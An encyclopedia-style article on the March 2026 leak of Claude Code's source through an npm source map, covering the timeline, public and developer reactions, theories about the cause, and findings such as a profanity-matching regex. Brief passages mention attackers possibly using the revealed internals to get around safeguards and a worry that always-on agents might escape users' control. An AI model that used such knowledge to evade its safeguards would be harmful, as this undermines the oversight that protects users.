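# Public and developer reaction to the Claude Code source leak

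## What was leaked and how it became public

Claude Code is an AI programming tool from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. On 31 March 2026 Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, pointed out on X that an ordinary update to the tool contained its source code, the readable text that programmers write, which Anthropic had kept private. Developers had already copied the code by the time the company withdrew the update. Over the following days they examined it, argued about what they found and rewrote it in other programming languages, while Anthropic used copyright law against the copies.

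People use Claude Code by typing requests in plain language, usually in a terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. It can read and edit a project's files and run the result. Anthropic calls it "an agentic coding tool" in a description reproduced on the site Tech Dev Notes. "Agentic" means that it works through a task in many steps instead of answering once. It needs a paid account or a connection through a cloud provider, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

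The leak exposed Claude Code's harness, the ordinary software that gives the Claude model tools, instructions, memory and permissions. The model itself, which did not leak, runs on remote servers and produces only text. The harness does the rest. When a user asks for a bug fix, the harness sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. If the model's reply names a file to open, the harness checks whether the user's settings allow it, opens the file and sends back the contents. This exchange continues until the job is done.

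Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that some of Claude Code's ability comes from this software and not from the model, so a competitor who understood it could improve a rival product. VentureBeat (2026) put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year, more than double the rate at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's total revenue at $19 billion. In early March, Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* showed 34.9 million downloads of the package in a month, including automated and repeat downloads.

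Claude Code was less secret before the leak than VentureBeat suggested when it called the leak "a literal blueprint" for competitors. Customers already had the program on their own machines in compressed form, and outside developers had reverse-engineered it before, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. But compression removes the programmers' own explanations. A commenter under the forum post *The Claude Code Source Leak* wrote that reverse engineering shows what code does "but not what the author was thinking". Axios thought the main new information was the unreleased features, which showed rivals what Anthropic was planning.

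### How the code got out

Anthropic writes Claude Code in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that catches more errors before the code runs. Before each release, a program called Bun combines the many source files into a single JavaScript file, cli.js, removes the comments, and shortens descriptive names to a letter or two. Anthropic then uploads the package to npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript software. It released new versions almost daily, and Ecosyste.ms listed five within about three days in early March. Version 2.1.88 looked like another routine release. Its release notes, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88*, list a flicker-free display mode and bug fixes.

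The package also contained cli.js.map, which appears next to cli.js in screenshots of the file list published by the security company SOCRadar. This was a source map, a debugging file that links compressed code back to the readable original. It was 59.8 MB. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (hari7261, 2026) reports that the program itself was 13.2 MB in a version released days later, so if the two versions were similar in size, the source map was more than four times as large as the program. Companies normally leave source maps out of what they publish, and people soon disagreed about which step had failed at Anthropic.

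Reports also disagreed about where the readable code had been. Axios and InfoQ (2026) wrote that the source map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage that anyone could download. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* suggests that this account came from Shou. *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026), from the security company Trend Micro, reports that the map itself contained all the code in sourcesContent, an optional field that can hold the full text of every original file. BestHub's *What the Claude Code Source Map Leak Reveals About AI Tool Security* describes a reconstruction that took the code directly from that field.

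The reconstruction is the better evidence, because nobody could have rebuilt the code from a map that held only a link. The map was therefore enough to recover the code without the archive. The archive was a second copy that was easier to use. VentureBeat reported that Shou's post linked directly to an archive, so readers did not have to unpack anything. Because of this second copy, removing the package from npm would not have cut off access. Penligent, a security site that compared the two accounts, still considered some details of the exact route unresolved.

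The leak exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript. Larger file counts also circulate, and these may include outside libraries. According to BestHub, the source map covered 4,756 files, of which 1,884 were Anthropic's own. The rest were presumably libraries that Bun had bundled with them.

### The timeline

The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was four hours ahead of US Eastern time that week.

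| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 22:06 | Anthropic builds version 2.1.88 |
| 30 March, 22:36 | Anthropic publishes it on npm |
| 31 March, 08:23 | Shou's post is on X by this time |
| 31 March, after the post | Anthropic withdraws the version; the exact hour is uncertain |
| 31 March, about 18:15 | Fortune publishes an article with Anthropic's statement |
| 31 March, 23:32 | Anthropic publishes the next version, 2.1.89 |

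The publication times come from npm's records, which hari7261 consulted on 5 April. A release manifest in a code archive at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives a build time that fits them closely. The file had been on npm for almost ten hours when people noticed it on the morning of 31 March, which VentureBeat and many others reported as the time of release.

It is less clear when Anthropic withdrew the package. The German technology site Heise reported in *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) that Anthropic had already replaced the package with a clean version before making any statement. pete-builds (2026), a compilation that appears to be machine-written, puts the removal in the evening. A detail from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, may reconcile the two accounts. A commenter in a thread that includes the user treexs noticed that Anthropic had at first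 only deprecated the version, not unpublished it. Deprecating a version on npm only attaches a warning, and the text of this one was "Unpublished". Anyone who relied on that text would have reported the package gone while the file was still there. Heise's "clean version" was probably an older release, since npm's records show no new one until 23:32. By 5 April, the download link for 2.1.88 returned an error, according to hari7261.

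Some timelines wrongly put the withdrawal before Shou's post, but the package was still there for people to inspect after it. The error probably comes from an unrelated attack on axios, another npm package (not the news outlet), malicious versions of which were available from 00:21 to 03:29 UTC that same morning. SentiSense's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source Code via npm Packaging Error* merges the two events and places the malicious code inside the Claude Code package for about three hours, which is how long the malicious axios versions were available. Timelines that give Shou's post as 04:23 UTC copied the Eastern time without converting it.

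### What Anthropic said, and what did not leak

Anthropic gave several news outlets the same statement, confirming that a Claude Code release had included "some internal source code". It called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and promised measures to prevent a repeat. It also said that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (passwords and access keys). The leaked code ran to half a million lines, which "some" understates, although it was only part of all the code Anthropic has written.

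Nolan reported that the weights of the Claude models did not leak either. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it cannot run without them. Anyone who got the leaked harness working would still have had to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or connect the harness to a different model.

Social media users soon exaggerated the leak, claiming that Anthropic had lost all its internal code. hari7261 reviewed the public evidence and found support only for the exposure of one build of one product. There was no evidence that Anthropic's other repositories, its training code or the systems on its servers had leaked. Some users also treated the system prompts, or standing instructions, of Anthropic's chat apps as part of the leak, although the company publishes them on purpose.

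The harness could still be useful to an attacker. Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security who reviewed the leak for Fortune, was less worried about direct access to Anthropic's models than about the internal interfaces and processes the code revealed. Paz thought sophisticated groups might use that knowledge to get around safeguards.

### Copies on GitHub

Most of the copying took place on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, and most of the numbers people quoted afterwards come from there. A project's store of code on GitHub is called a repository. A fork is a copy that a user makes with GitHub's copying function, and GitHub keeps it linked to the original. A mirror is a copy that someone uploads separately, without that link. A star is a public bookmark that a user adds with one click, and it shows only that the user found the repository worth marking.

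Within hours, one repository with the full source had more than 1,100 stars and 1,900 forks (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic Left 512,000 Lines of TypeScript in a Public npm Package*). By the time Anthropic pulled the package, the fork count had passed 41,000, according to WeAreDevelopers (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Forking takes hardly more effort than starring, so neither figure shows how many people read the code. The forks still mattered more to Anthropic because each was another copy.

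### Two earlier leaks

Anthropic had made much the same mistake before. According to Nolan, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and Anthropic removed the software and took the public code down. CodePawl reported in *Claude Code source code leaked again via npm source map* that one person still recovered the code from a text editor's undo history. CodePawl counted the 2026 leak as at least the third of its kind, while Axios counted it as the second.

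On 26 March, days before the Claude Code leak, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model called Mythos. The draft described the model as larger and more capable than anything Anthropic then sold, and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The two leaks had no known technical connection, since the files came from a badly configured publishing system and the code from an npm package. But they came five days apart, at a company that, as Axios put it, "sells itself as the safety-first AI lab", and many people treated them as a single story.

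Commentators disagreed about whether the leak was an accident. In *Anthropic Did It Again*, the newsletter writer aifrankly blamed carelessness for both this incident and an earlier one, writing, "Same company. Different boring system." One commenter under *The Claude Code Source Leak* called it "suspicious as hell" and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was abroad at the time. Explanations suggested in the same discussion included overworked staff and "enemy action". The developer alex000kim (2026), who had copied the code that day, reported that people on X were wondering whether an insider was behind the leak, and answered, "Probably not, but it’s a bad look either way."

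## The X post and how the news spread

Chaofan Shou announced the leak on X under the handle @Fried_rice. Shou wrote that Claude Code's source "has been leaked via a map file in their npm registry!" and, on a second line, added "Code:" and a link. Sharma described the post as a single line with no screenshot, but ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reproduced it with the link and an attached image.

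Shou posted at 08:23:33 UTC on 31 March, according to the post's ID number, which encodes the time of posting. This matches the 4:23 am Eastern time given by VentureBeat and the Indian news site LatestLY. The ID appears in a list of links under *Claude Code's source code has been leaked via a map file*, an automated summary of the main Hacker News thread.

Anthropic had already published the code itself when Shou, a Solayer Labs intern, drew attention to it and provided a convenient download. Some accounts nevertheless said that Shou leaked it. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that Shou "unlocked the code and published it". *Claude Code's Source Code Leaks Via npm Source Maps*, Grady Martin's submission to the technology forum Slashdot, says that a security researcher leaked it, which is also how InfoQ described Shou.

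### What the direct link changed

The link led to the archive, a file called src.zip, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. If Shou had only described the mistake, readers would have had to download version 2.1.88, find the source map and run a short script to turn it back into files. Many programmers could do that in minutes, so the code would very likely have spread anyway. But the link made the code available to people who would not have bothered to run a script, and it gave everyone the same ready-made folder to upload to GitHub.

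Ludditus' *Dafuq*, a blog post that collected reactions as they came in, quotes the Hacker News user blobbers, who found it "a little bit shocking" that the archive was still available hours later.

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the problem before publishing. It is unclear whether Shou contacted Anthropic first, and few people seem to have argued about it. Somebody on Slashdot titled a comment "Quite a dick move", which could have referred to Shou or Anthropic. People on Hacker News worried more about their own conduct. blobbers asked whether it was legal to study the code and then build something similar, or whether programmers should treat it as "tainted goods". According to the automated summary, others saw no moral problem because AI models had been trained on billions of lines of open-source code.

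Shou arguably should have warned Anthropic. A private message would have given the company a chance to withdraw the package and delete the archive while almost nobody knew about the leak. But anyone who had installed version 2.1.88 from npm already had the source map on their computer, and with so many users, somebody else might have noticed it that day. A warning would probably have prevented most of the copying, but could not have guaranteed that the code stayed private.

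### Thirty million views

India's Firstpost, in *Anthropic confirms Claude code source leak, says no sensitive data exposed* (2026), and Pakistan's Dawn, in *Anthropic releases part of AI tool source code in ‘error’*, soon reported the post's view count to general readers. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by the company behind the coding tool Kilo Code, gives a later figure.

| Time of the count | Views | Increase since the previous row | Reported by |
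|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, about two hours after the post | over 3.1 million | | PiunikaWeb |
| By 02:34 UTC on 1 April | over 21 million | about 18 million | Firstpost |
| Early on 1 April | over 29 million | about 8 million | Dawn |
| 1 April | over 30 million | about 1 million | ForkLog |
| By 2 April | over 32 million | about 2 million | Kilo |

The post gained roughly 1.5 million views an hour at first and averaged at least 1.1 million an hour over the next 16 hours. The true average was probably higher, because LatestLY printed the same figure of 21 million as Firstpost, which suggests that both took an older number from a common source. Growth then slowed. If the counts of 29 million and 32 million were a day apart, the post was gaining about 125,000 views an hour by then, less than a tenth of its initial rate. About nine-tenths of the views in the table had come by early on 1 April.

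Two other counts fit this pattern. Virtual Uncle's *Anthropic Accidentally Open-Sourced Claude Code This Morning* (2026) gave 20.6 million on 31 March, and the website Live in the Future gave an undated count of 28.8 million.

These figures are view counts, not numbers of people. X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post in the main feed, in search results or on the author's profile. Someone who sees the post on a laptop and again on a phone adds two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. A view does not show that anyone read the post or opened the link. Virtual Uncle reported 34,000 likes alongside the 20.6 million views, or about one like for every 600 views. The number of people who downloaded the archive is unknown.

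### What each audience talked about

On X, people mostly shared single discoveries. PiunikaWeb noticed that within a couple of hours somebody had replied to Shou with a screenshot of notes on an unreleased virtual pet. The developer Wes Bos posted the list of whimsical verbs that Claude Code displays while working. Kilo recorded 374,900 views for that post, about one per cent as many as Shou's had.

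Commenters on Hacker News had a more technical argument about whether the leak mattered. Some thought it did not, because anyone determined enough could already reverse-engineer the compressed program, and they suggested that Anthropic make the code open source. The user treexs disagreed in a comment that Ludditus copied, writing that the big loss was the company's product plans, which readers could now see from its feature flags, the switches that keep unfinished features turned off. Another commenter called the program "clearly a pile of vibe-coded garbage", meaning that an AI had written it with little human checking, and thought that publication would at least bring in "a pair of human eyes".

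Commenters also made many jokes, such as comparing Anthropic's half-finished withdrawal of the package to asking Claude to unpublish something and getting a deprecation instead. One commenter worked out how the virtual pet was generated and built a website that showed users in advance which animal they would get.

Reactions on Reddit varied by forum. The biggest thread Kilo found there had more than 3,700 upvotes and was on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run AI models on their own computers. Users there wanted to learn from Claude Code's design how to build a similar tool around a model they could download. According to Sharma, Reddit users also called the leak "Christmas morning for competitors".

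Many readers of r/ClaudeAI were paying customers, and users had complained for days that Claude Code was using up their allowances much too fast. In a thread with more than 1,800 upvotes, one user described giving the leaked code to Codex, a rival coding tool from OpenAI, and asking it to find the cause. Codex found a bug and wrote a fix. The user reported that usage had been normal since then, but had tested the fix for only two hours.

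An Anthropic developer then joined the thread, according to a summary that Ludditus reproduced. The developer confirmed the bug and promised a fix in the next release, but called it a "<1% win", far too small to explain the complaints. Ludditus was not satisfied and wrote, "this is not a bug; this is stealing!" The customer who found the bug had done so soon after the leak, using a competitor's AI to examine Anthropic's private code.

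The same anger appeared on Slashdot, where one person found it suspicious that the site had covered the leak but not the usage limits. The discussion there was smaller, with only 65 comments, and more sceptical. Much of it was about why Anthropic had written the tool in TypeScript. One commenter argued that a program that spends 99.9% of its time waiting doesn't need a fast language, and another replied that Claude Code redraws its display 60 times a second, whether or not it needs to. A third went through Martin's summary of the leak point by point and complained that users of such tools already knew most of it.

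A self-described non-programmer on Slashdot asked how bad the leak was for Anthropic. One commenter answered "Not at all bad", arguing that competitors such as Codex were already open source. Another thought the leak had exposed a lot of expensive work and would at least give competitors some ideas.

Chinese developers also studied the code. Sina's *Claude Code 源码泄露* (2026) is a repost of an article from the programming site CSDN, and its title describes the leak as an open course in AI engineering worth 100 million yuan. After reading the code, the writer no longer believed that a leading AI product's advantage lay in its model. Sina carried the piece on 27 June, almost three months after the leak. One article is little evidence of Chinese opinion as a whole, but the writer, much like users of r/LocalLLaMA, saw the harness as something to learn from.

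### Why the fork counts disagree

Reported counts of the code's GitHub forks range from about 41,000 to more than 80,000, and the early counts are much lower. One of the most useful early counts comes from チャエン (2026), a Japanese businessperson who posts AI news on X as masahirochaen, because the post has an exact time.

| Time of the count | Stars | Forks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours of Shou's post | over 1,100 | 1,900 | Sharma |
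| 31 March, 16:33 UTC | nearly 40,000 | 50,000 | チャエン |
| Undated | not given | almost 61,000 | Ludditus |
| Before Anthropic's takedown notices | 84,000 | 82,000 | Kilo |

Reported totals differ partly because the numbers rose so quickly that two journalists looking a few hours apart would have seen very different figures. The Wall Street Journal's 41,000 forks would fit between the first two rows.

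But people were also counting different repositories. When GitHub later removed copies at Anthropic's request, it disabled more than 8,100 repositories, which PiunikaWeb (2026) described as the user nirholas's copy and all its forks. A network of that size cannot contain 82,000 forks, so that count must come from another repository.

The most likely candidate is the repository チャエン described. Its owner, the developer Sigrid Jin, had by then replaced the leaked code with a rewrite in another programming language, which became Claw Code. A GitHub repository keeps its stars and forks when its owner changes the contents. If this was the repository with 82,000 forks, the total includes both people who copied Anthropic's code and people who copied the rewrite, and nobody has published separate figures. Kilo lists the "main GitHub mirror" and Claw Code as two projects, but may have counted the same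 repository at two different times.

The switch confused people. One Slashdot commenter reported that the code was gone from the GitHub page everyone was pointing to. Another found an AI-made conversion by "some guy in Korea" there and concluded that the whole leak was probably a deception.

The repository also had more forks than stars in the first two rows of the table, which is unusual because far more people normally bookmark a project than copy it. Many of those who forked it probably expected Anthropic to have the code removed and wanted their own copy first. By the last row the stars had caught up, perhaps because later visitors were more interested in following the rewrite than in saving the original.

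A commenter under Kilo's timeline reported that people had submitted the leaked files to Anthropic's public GitHub repository for Claude Code as pull requests, which are proposed code changes. One had been closed without Anthropic accepting it, and at least three more were still open. The commenter warned that there was no guarantee that any of these copies were authentic or unaltered.

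## How people explained the mistake

Anthropic blamed human error on the day of the leak but did not explain what the person had done wrong. Some developers soon blamed a bug in Bun, the program that builds Claude Code, and others suspected that an AI had made the mistake. A few thought Anthropic had leaked the code on purpose. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, replied to some of them on X that night.

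### A missed step in the release

Cherny wrote that the leak was "not related to bun. Just a developer error", according to *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source*. In another post, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*, Cherny explained that releasing Claude Code involved a few manual steps and that the team had done one of them incorrectly. Cherny also said that such a mistake is never one person's fault. ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* takes its title from Cherny's explanation. The team had already automated more of the process and planned further changes.

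Cherny argued that people sometimes get a step wrong, so a company should not rely on them always getting it right. A "developer error" could therefore cause the leak without any developer being to blame. Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, also blamed "process errors" in an interview on 1 April, and connected them to Claude Code's "incredibly rapid release cycle". VentureBeat counted more than a dozen releases in March, each of which was another chance to make a mistake if it needed manual work.

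Neither Cherny nor Smith named the step that went wrong. Many bloggers confidently blamed a missing line in .npmignore, a file that lists what npm should leave out of a package. This is possible, but .npmignore stays in place from one release to the next. If the line had always been missing, earlier versions would probably have exposed their source maps too, unless something else in the build had changed. Cherny's account of a step that went wrong in one release fits the evidence better.

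Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, suspected that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had, which is not very reassuring because it means the normal safeguards let the file through. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* lists four precautions that would have helped, including an automatic check that blocks any package containing a source map. A similar leak in February 2025 had given Anthropic particular reason to use such a check.

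### The bug in Bun

Bun was an obvious possible cause. Anthropic had bought it at the end of 2025, and on 11 March somebody had reported that it was serving source maps when it should not. The blog post *Claude Code Source Code Leak* (2026) blamed a Bun bug for the whole incident. Hegde's *The Great Claude Code Leak of 2026* listed the bug as one of several causes and noted that it had been open for 20 days.

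But the bug was in Bun's web server, which sends pages to people's browsers, not in the part of Bun that combines source files. Programmers tell the server whether a site is in development, when source maps are useful, or open to the public. The server offered the maps either way. The proposed repair, *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026), changes only the server's code and adds a test.

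A fault in Bun's web server could not have put Claude Code's source map in the npm package where people found it. Claude Code has no web pages for that server to send. *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) quotes a reply in which Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, made the same argument. Sumner and Cherny both had reason to defend a product that Anthropic owned, but the repair, which is public, supports their explanation.

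Claude wrote the fix on the day of the bug report, and Claude's automated reviews approved it three times. The fix was still waiting on 23 March, when a contributor asked Sumner, "did Claude's code review get stuck?"

### Whether an AI was to blame

Anthropic had encouraged the suspicion that Claude was responsible. Earlier in 2026, Cherny had boasted on X that AI wrote "pretty much 100 percent" of the company's code. He said it had written all of his code for more than two months, including small edits. Tangermann discussed these remarks alongside the leak in *The Fact That Anthropic Has Been Boasting About How Much Its Development*, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether an AI agent had played any part. The research firm Gartner, citing Anthropic's disclosures, put the AI-written share of Claude Code at 90%.

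If Claude wrote nearly everything, it might well have written the release settings too. But Cherny's claim was about writing code, and the leak happened when Anthropic packaged and published it. The same mistake would have exposed code written entirely by hand. Cherny also called the failed step manual, which suggests that a person carried it out. Claude could still have written a faulty script or setting, but Anthropic has not published enough about the release for outsiders to check.

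Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted programmers expose more than they should. VentureBeat cited the security company GitGuardian, which found passwords or access keys in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public changes on GitHub. GitGuardian blamed human failures that AI's speed had made worse, not a simple defect in the tool. Its figures are only weak evidence about the leak, since a stray source map is a different kind of mistake.

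The theory is more convincing as a complaint about speed. A developer writing on pinishv.pages.dev argued, "The risk isn't the AI. It's what you skip because you're moving fast." Smith's remark about the release cycle partly supports this. So does Cherny's later observation, reported by Fortune (2026) in June, that when a company automates one stage of its work, the delays move to the next. At Anthropic, Claude Code had sped up coding so much that review became the bottleneck, and the company gave review to Claude as well. Publishing a release still involved manual steps in March, so it may have been under the same pressure.

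### The publicity-stunt theory

Because the leak came the day before April Fools' Day, some people thought it was a joke. The X user sachinyadav699 claimed that Anthropic had confirmed it was a joke and that the code was "completely fake", and included what looked like a page from Claude's blog. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (2026) found that the page appeared to be fake, and Anthropic told the fact-checkers by email on 2 April that the leak was a real mistake. A customer had also used the code to find a bug that an Anthropic developer then confirmed, which showed that the code was genuine.

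An actual April Fools' joke added to the confusion. A blogger at rentierdigital.xyz had built a fake repository of leaked Claude Code source, which printed a picture of a fish and a message calling the visitor gullible. The blogger then found out there had been a real leak (*Anthropic Just Open-Sourced Claude Code (I Cloned the Repo)*).

Other people accepted that the code was real but suspected Anthropic had released it deliberately. In *Was Anthropic’s Claude Source Code Leak Actually a Marketing Stunt?*, Jadvani thought the accident "doesn't add up". Piracy Monitor's *Human error leaks underpinnings of Anthropic’s Claude Code to competitors* reported that some analysts also wondered whether the leak was a marketing ploy, because it mentioned an unreleased model. Hegde made the most detailed case for the theory, without claiming to believe it.

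| Hegde's argument for a stunt | Problem with it |
|---|---|
| The code contained a virtual pet due to appear on 1–7 April, so the leak worked as a preview | A release made on 31 March would naturally contain a feature due the next day |
| Anthropic owned Bun but left the source-map bug open | The bug did not cause the leak |
| Claude Code had a feature for keeping internal names secret, yet its whole source got out | That feature, Undercover Mode, covers Claude's contributions to public projects, not npm packages |
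| Anthropic had angered developers with legal threats against OpenCode, a rival tool, and the leak won them back | A company can benefit from an accident |
| Anthropic made little effort to remove the copies | Its takedown request led GitHub to disable more than 8,100 repositories |
| Two leaks in five days both drew attention to future products | Carelessness would also explain two leaks |

Hegde concluded that human error was the most likely explanation. The leak had shown competitors what Anthropic was about to launch, and a company hoping to go public would not want to tell investors that it had published its own source code. Both are good objections to the idea that the leak was a stunt. Hegde also argued that nobody would time a stunt to coincide with the malware attack on the axios package, but this argument is weaker because Anthropic may not have known about the attack when it published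 the update.

thecynicalnerd.bearblog.dev's *Check the Basement* pointed out that the takedowns are better evidence against a stunt because they cost money and effort. The way the leak became public also makes a plan seem unlikely, since Anthropic would have had to hide the code in a debugging file and wait for a stranger to notice.

### Analysts, the press and officials

Journalists mostly accepted that the leak was an accident and asked what it showed about Anthropic. Axios ended its article by contrasting the leak with the company's "safety-first" image, though it did not expect the leak to ruin the company. Axios cybersecurity writer Sam Sabin argued that AI companies' own security now matters as much as other organisations' defences against hackers who use AI.

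The contrast between the mistake and Anthropic's image as a safety-focused company is only partly fair. AI safety is mainly about what models do and how people might misuse them, and a packaging mistake is not direct evidence about either. But Anthropic also asks the public to trust its internal procedures, and a basic one failed.

Security specialists judged the leak differently. In IT Brew's *Anthropic code leak exposed Claude information* (2026), some interviewees thought it was less dire than it looked. In IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), the advisers quoted wanted companies to treat control over software releases as a frontline security priority. These views are compatible, since a leak can do limited damage and still expose a bad process.

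Gartner, which advises companies on what technology to buy, was more critical. In a note to subscribers, summarised by VentureBeat, it called Anthropic's run of incidents in March a "systemic signal". It saw a gap between the quality of the company's products and the discipline of its operations, and thought customers should consider this when choosing a supplier. It also observed that ordinary security tools can catch exposed source maps, and that Apple and the identity-checking company Persona had made the same mistake within the past year.

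VentureBeat's own reporting partly supported the word "systemic". Anthropic had more than a dozen incidents in March but had published only one detailed account of what went wrong. Outside monitoring services had noticed failures 15 to 30 minutes before the company's status page showed them. Gartner advised customers to ask for published service guarantees, a public record of outages and written plans for handling incidents, and to set up their systems so that they could change suppliers within 30 days.

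Gartner still ranked Anthropic highly after the warning. On 20 May it named Anthropic, Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI as the four Leaders in its first report on AI coding agents for businesses, according to Virtualization Review's *AI Firms Push Cloud Giants from 'Leaders' Quadrant in Gartner AI Coding* (2026).

Several writers also connected the leak to Anthropic's expected share offering. Investors had recently valued the company at $380 billion. Tangermann thought the incident "couldn't have come at a worse time", but did not cite any investor who had changed their mind because of it.

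The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that lists the leak as an "AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. The entry, *Anthropic's Claude Source Code Leak Reveals Ambitious AI Agent Capabilities*, carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views, and an AI wrote the explanation for the label.

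That explanation is also mostly about models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about companies that hold back their strongest systems, rather than the leak. The same text appears further down the page as the assessment of a Chinese article on those topics. Of the four articles in the entry, all dated 25 April, two are about complaints that Claude's performance had got worse. Only one is clearly about the leak, and the main risk the AI identified there was that Anthropic's planned always-on agents might escape their users' control. The label is therefore poor evidence that the packaging mistake itself was dangerous.

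Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the leak on 2 April. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he called Claude "a critical part of our national security operations" and warned that the United States would lose an advantage if somebody replicated it. The leaked code was not enough to replicate Claude, because it did not include the model.

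Gottheimer began his letter by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and criticised the Trump administration for barring Claude from government contracts. But he also asked why Anthropic had weakened some of its internal safety rules, how attackers might misuse Claude, and whether the company was open to further attacks. He urged Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers.

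As Anthropic's response, Axios printed only the statement the company had given on the day of the leak, which answered none of these questions. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the letter in public. Gottheimer later praised the company in his office's press release, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, but that was about a different request, that Anthropic drop confidentiality terms that kept organisations from warning one another about security flaws.

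## What developers found in the code

The code ran to half a million lines, too many to read in a day, so most people searched it for striking details and shared what they found. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* compared the scene to a new iPhone "on teardown day".

Alex Kim, an independent developer who writes as alex000kim, was the most influential reader of the code. Kim spent the morning of 31 March reading the source alongside the Hacker News comments, then published a list of the oddest findings. Kilo, WeAreDevelopers and the AkitaOnRails post *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* all pointed readers to the list, so several articles that report the same detail may all be repeating Kim.

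In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the files for the names of outside companies and found more than 120. They were writing for businesses that sell tools to programmers, whose products Claude Code can handle differently if it recognises them, for example by displaying their output more neatly. Aras went through the code itself in *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*. According to WeAreDevelopers, somebody turned the material into a 50-part engineering course within a couple of days.

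Some developers used AI tools to read the leaked code and write about it. The blogger at AkitaOnRails began an article about the leak in Claude Code, reached the usage limit on a paid plan and finished it in Codex. The X user thekitze asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade the whole codebase.

A forum thread, *Claude Code's entire source just leaked (512K lines)*, listed a file called QueryEngine.ts as 46,000 lines long. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave its size as 47 kilobytes, which would leave about one character per line. Someone had evidently mistaken the file's size for its length. One person replied in the thread, "reading source code != understanding source code" ("!=" means "is not equal to").

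Reports differed even on the total length of the code. *What 163K Lines of TypeScript Reveal About Anthropic's Engineering*, a summary of Reddit posts and news articles, gave a total of 163,318 lines, less than a third of the usual figure of 512,000.

### The list of angry words

The finding Hacker News users discussed most was a short list of swear words and complaints. Claude Code compares each user message with the list and records whether anything matched. It uses a regular expression, or regex, a decades-old way of searching for fixed patterns of characters, so the check involves no AI and ignores what a sentence means.

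| Message | Does it match? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "this sucks" | Yes | The phrase is on the list |
| "this really sucks" | No | The extra word breaks up the phrase |
| "this does not work" | No | It contains nothing on the list |
| "the awful bug is gone, thank you" | Yes | "Awful" matches whatever it describes |
| "show me the diffs" | No | "ffs" is on the list, but only as a separate word |

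The list is also entirely in English, so a French curse would not have counted. A French speaker on Hacker News admitted to saying "damn it" to a chatbot more than once.

Many programmers found it funny that Anthropic, which sells some of the best language software in the world, had used a word list to judge its customers' mood. One compared it to "a truck company using horses to transport parts". Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quoted an analysis in which Kim called it "peak irony". Kim was also among those who defended the word list, telling the magazine that checking a message against a list costs practically nothing, whereas asking a language model to judge every message would be expensive with so many users.

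Defenders also pointed to the pattern's speed. One commenter guessed that it was 10,000 times faster than the quickest call to a model, and another thought even that was far too low. Defenders' guesses at how much of the anger it caught ranged from 75% to 99%, but a sceptic correctly replied that "no one has any idea".

The list's accuracy may not matter much if Anthropic only wants to compare one release with the next. Suppose the list catches one angry message in five. If a bad update doubles the number of angry messages, the number of matches should double too. The comparison would mislead only if something else changed at the same time, such as the share of users writing in English.

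Anthropic did not reply when Scientific American asked for comment. The magazine instead printed Kim's explanation that the list was "just a product health metric" and had no effect on Claude's answers. The leaked code is consistent with this. A Hacker News commenter who looked for every use of the result found only an instruction to log it, along with whether the user had typed something like "keep going". Another reader found a prompt that seemed meant to get Anthropic's own staff to report a problem when they got frustrated.

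Some customers suspected that swearing made Claude perform worse, but nothing people found in the harness does that. The harness sends the model the whole message, including the swearing, so an angry message could still change the answer.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Scientific American that what a company does with such a signal is "a separate governance question" from how simple it is. A company might collect it for one purpose and later use it for another. Labels make it easy to sort millions of messages, or the people who wrote them, by mood, though each label adds little to the full message text that subscribers already send Anthropic. The leaked code does not show whether Anthropic sorts them this way, because the systems that receive the log are on the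 company's servers.

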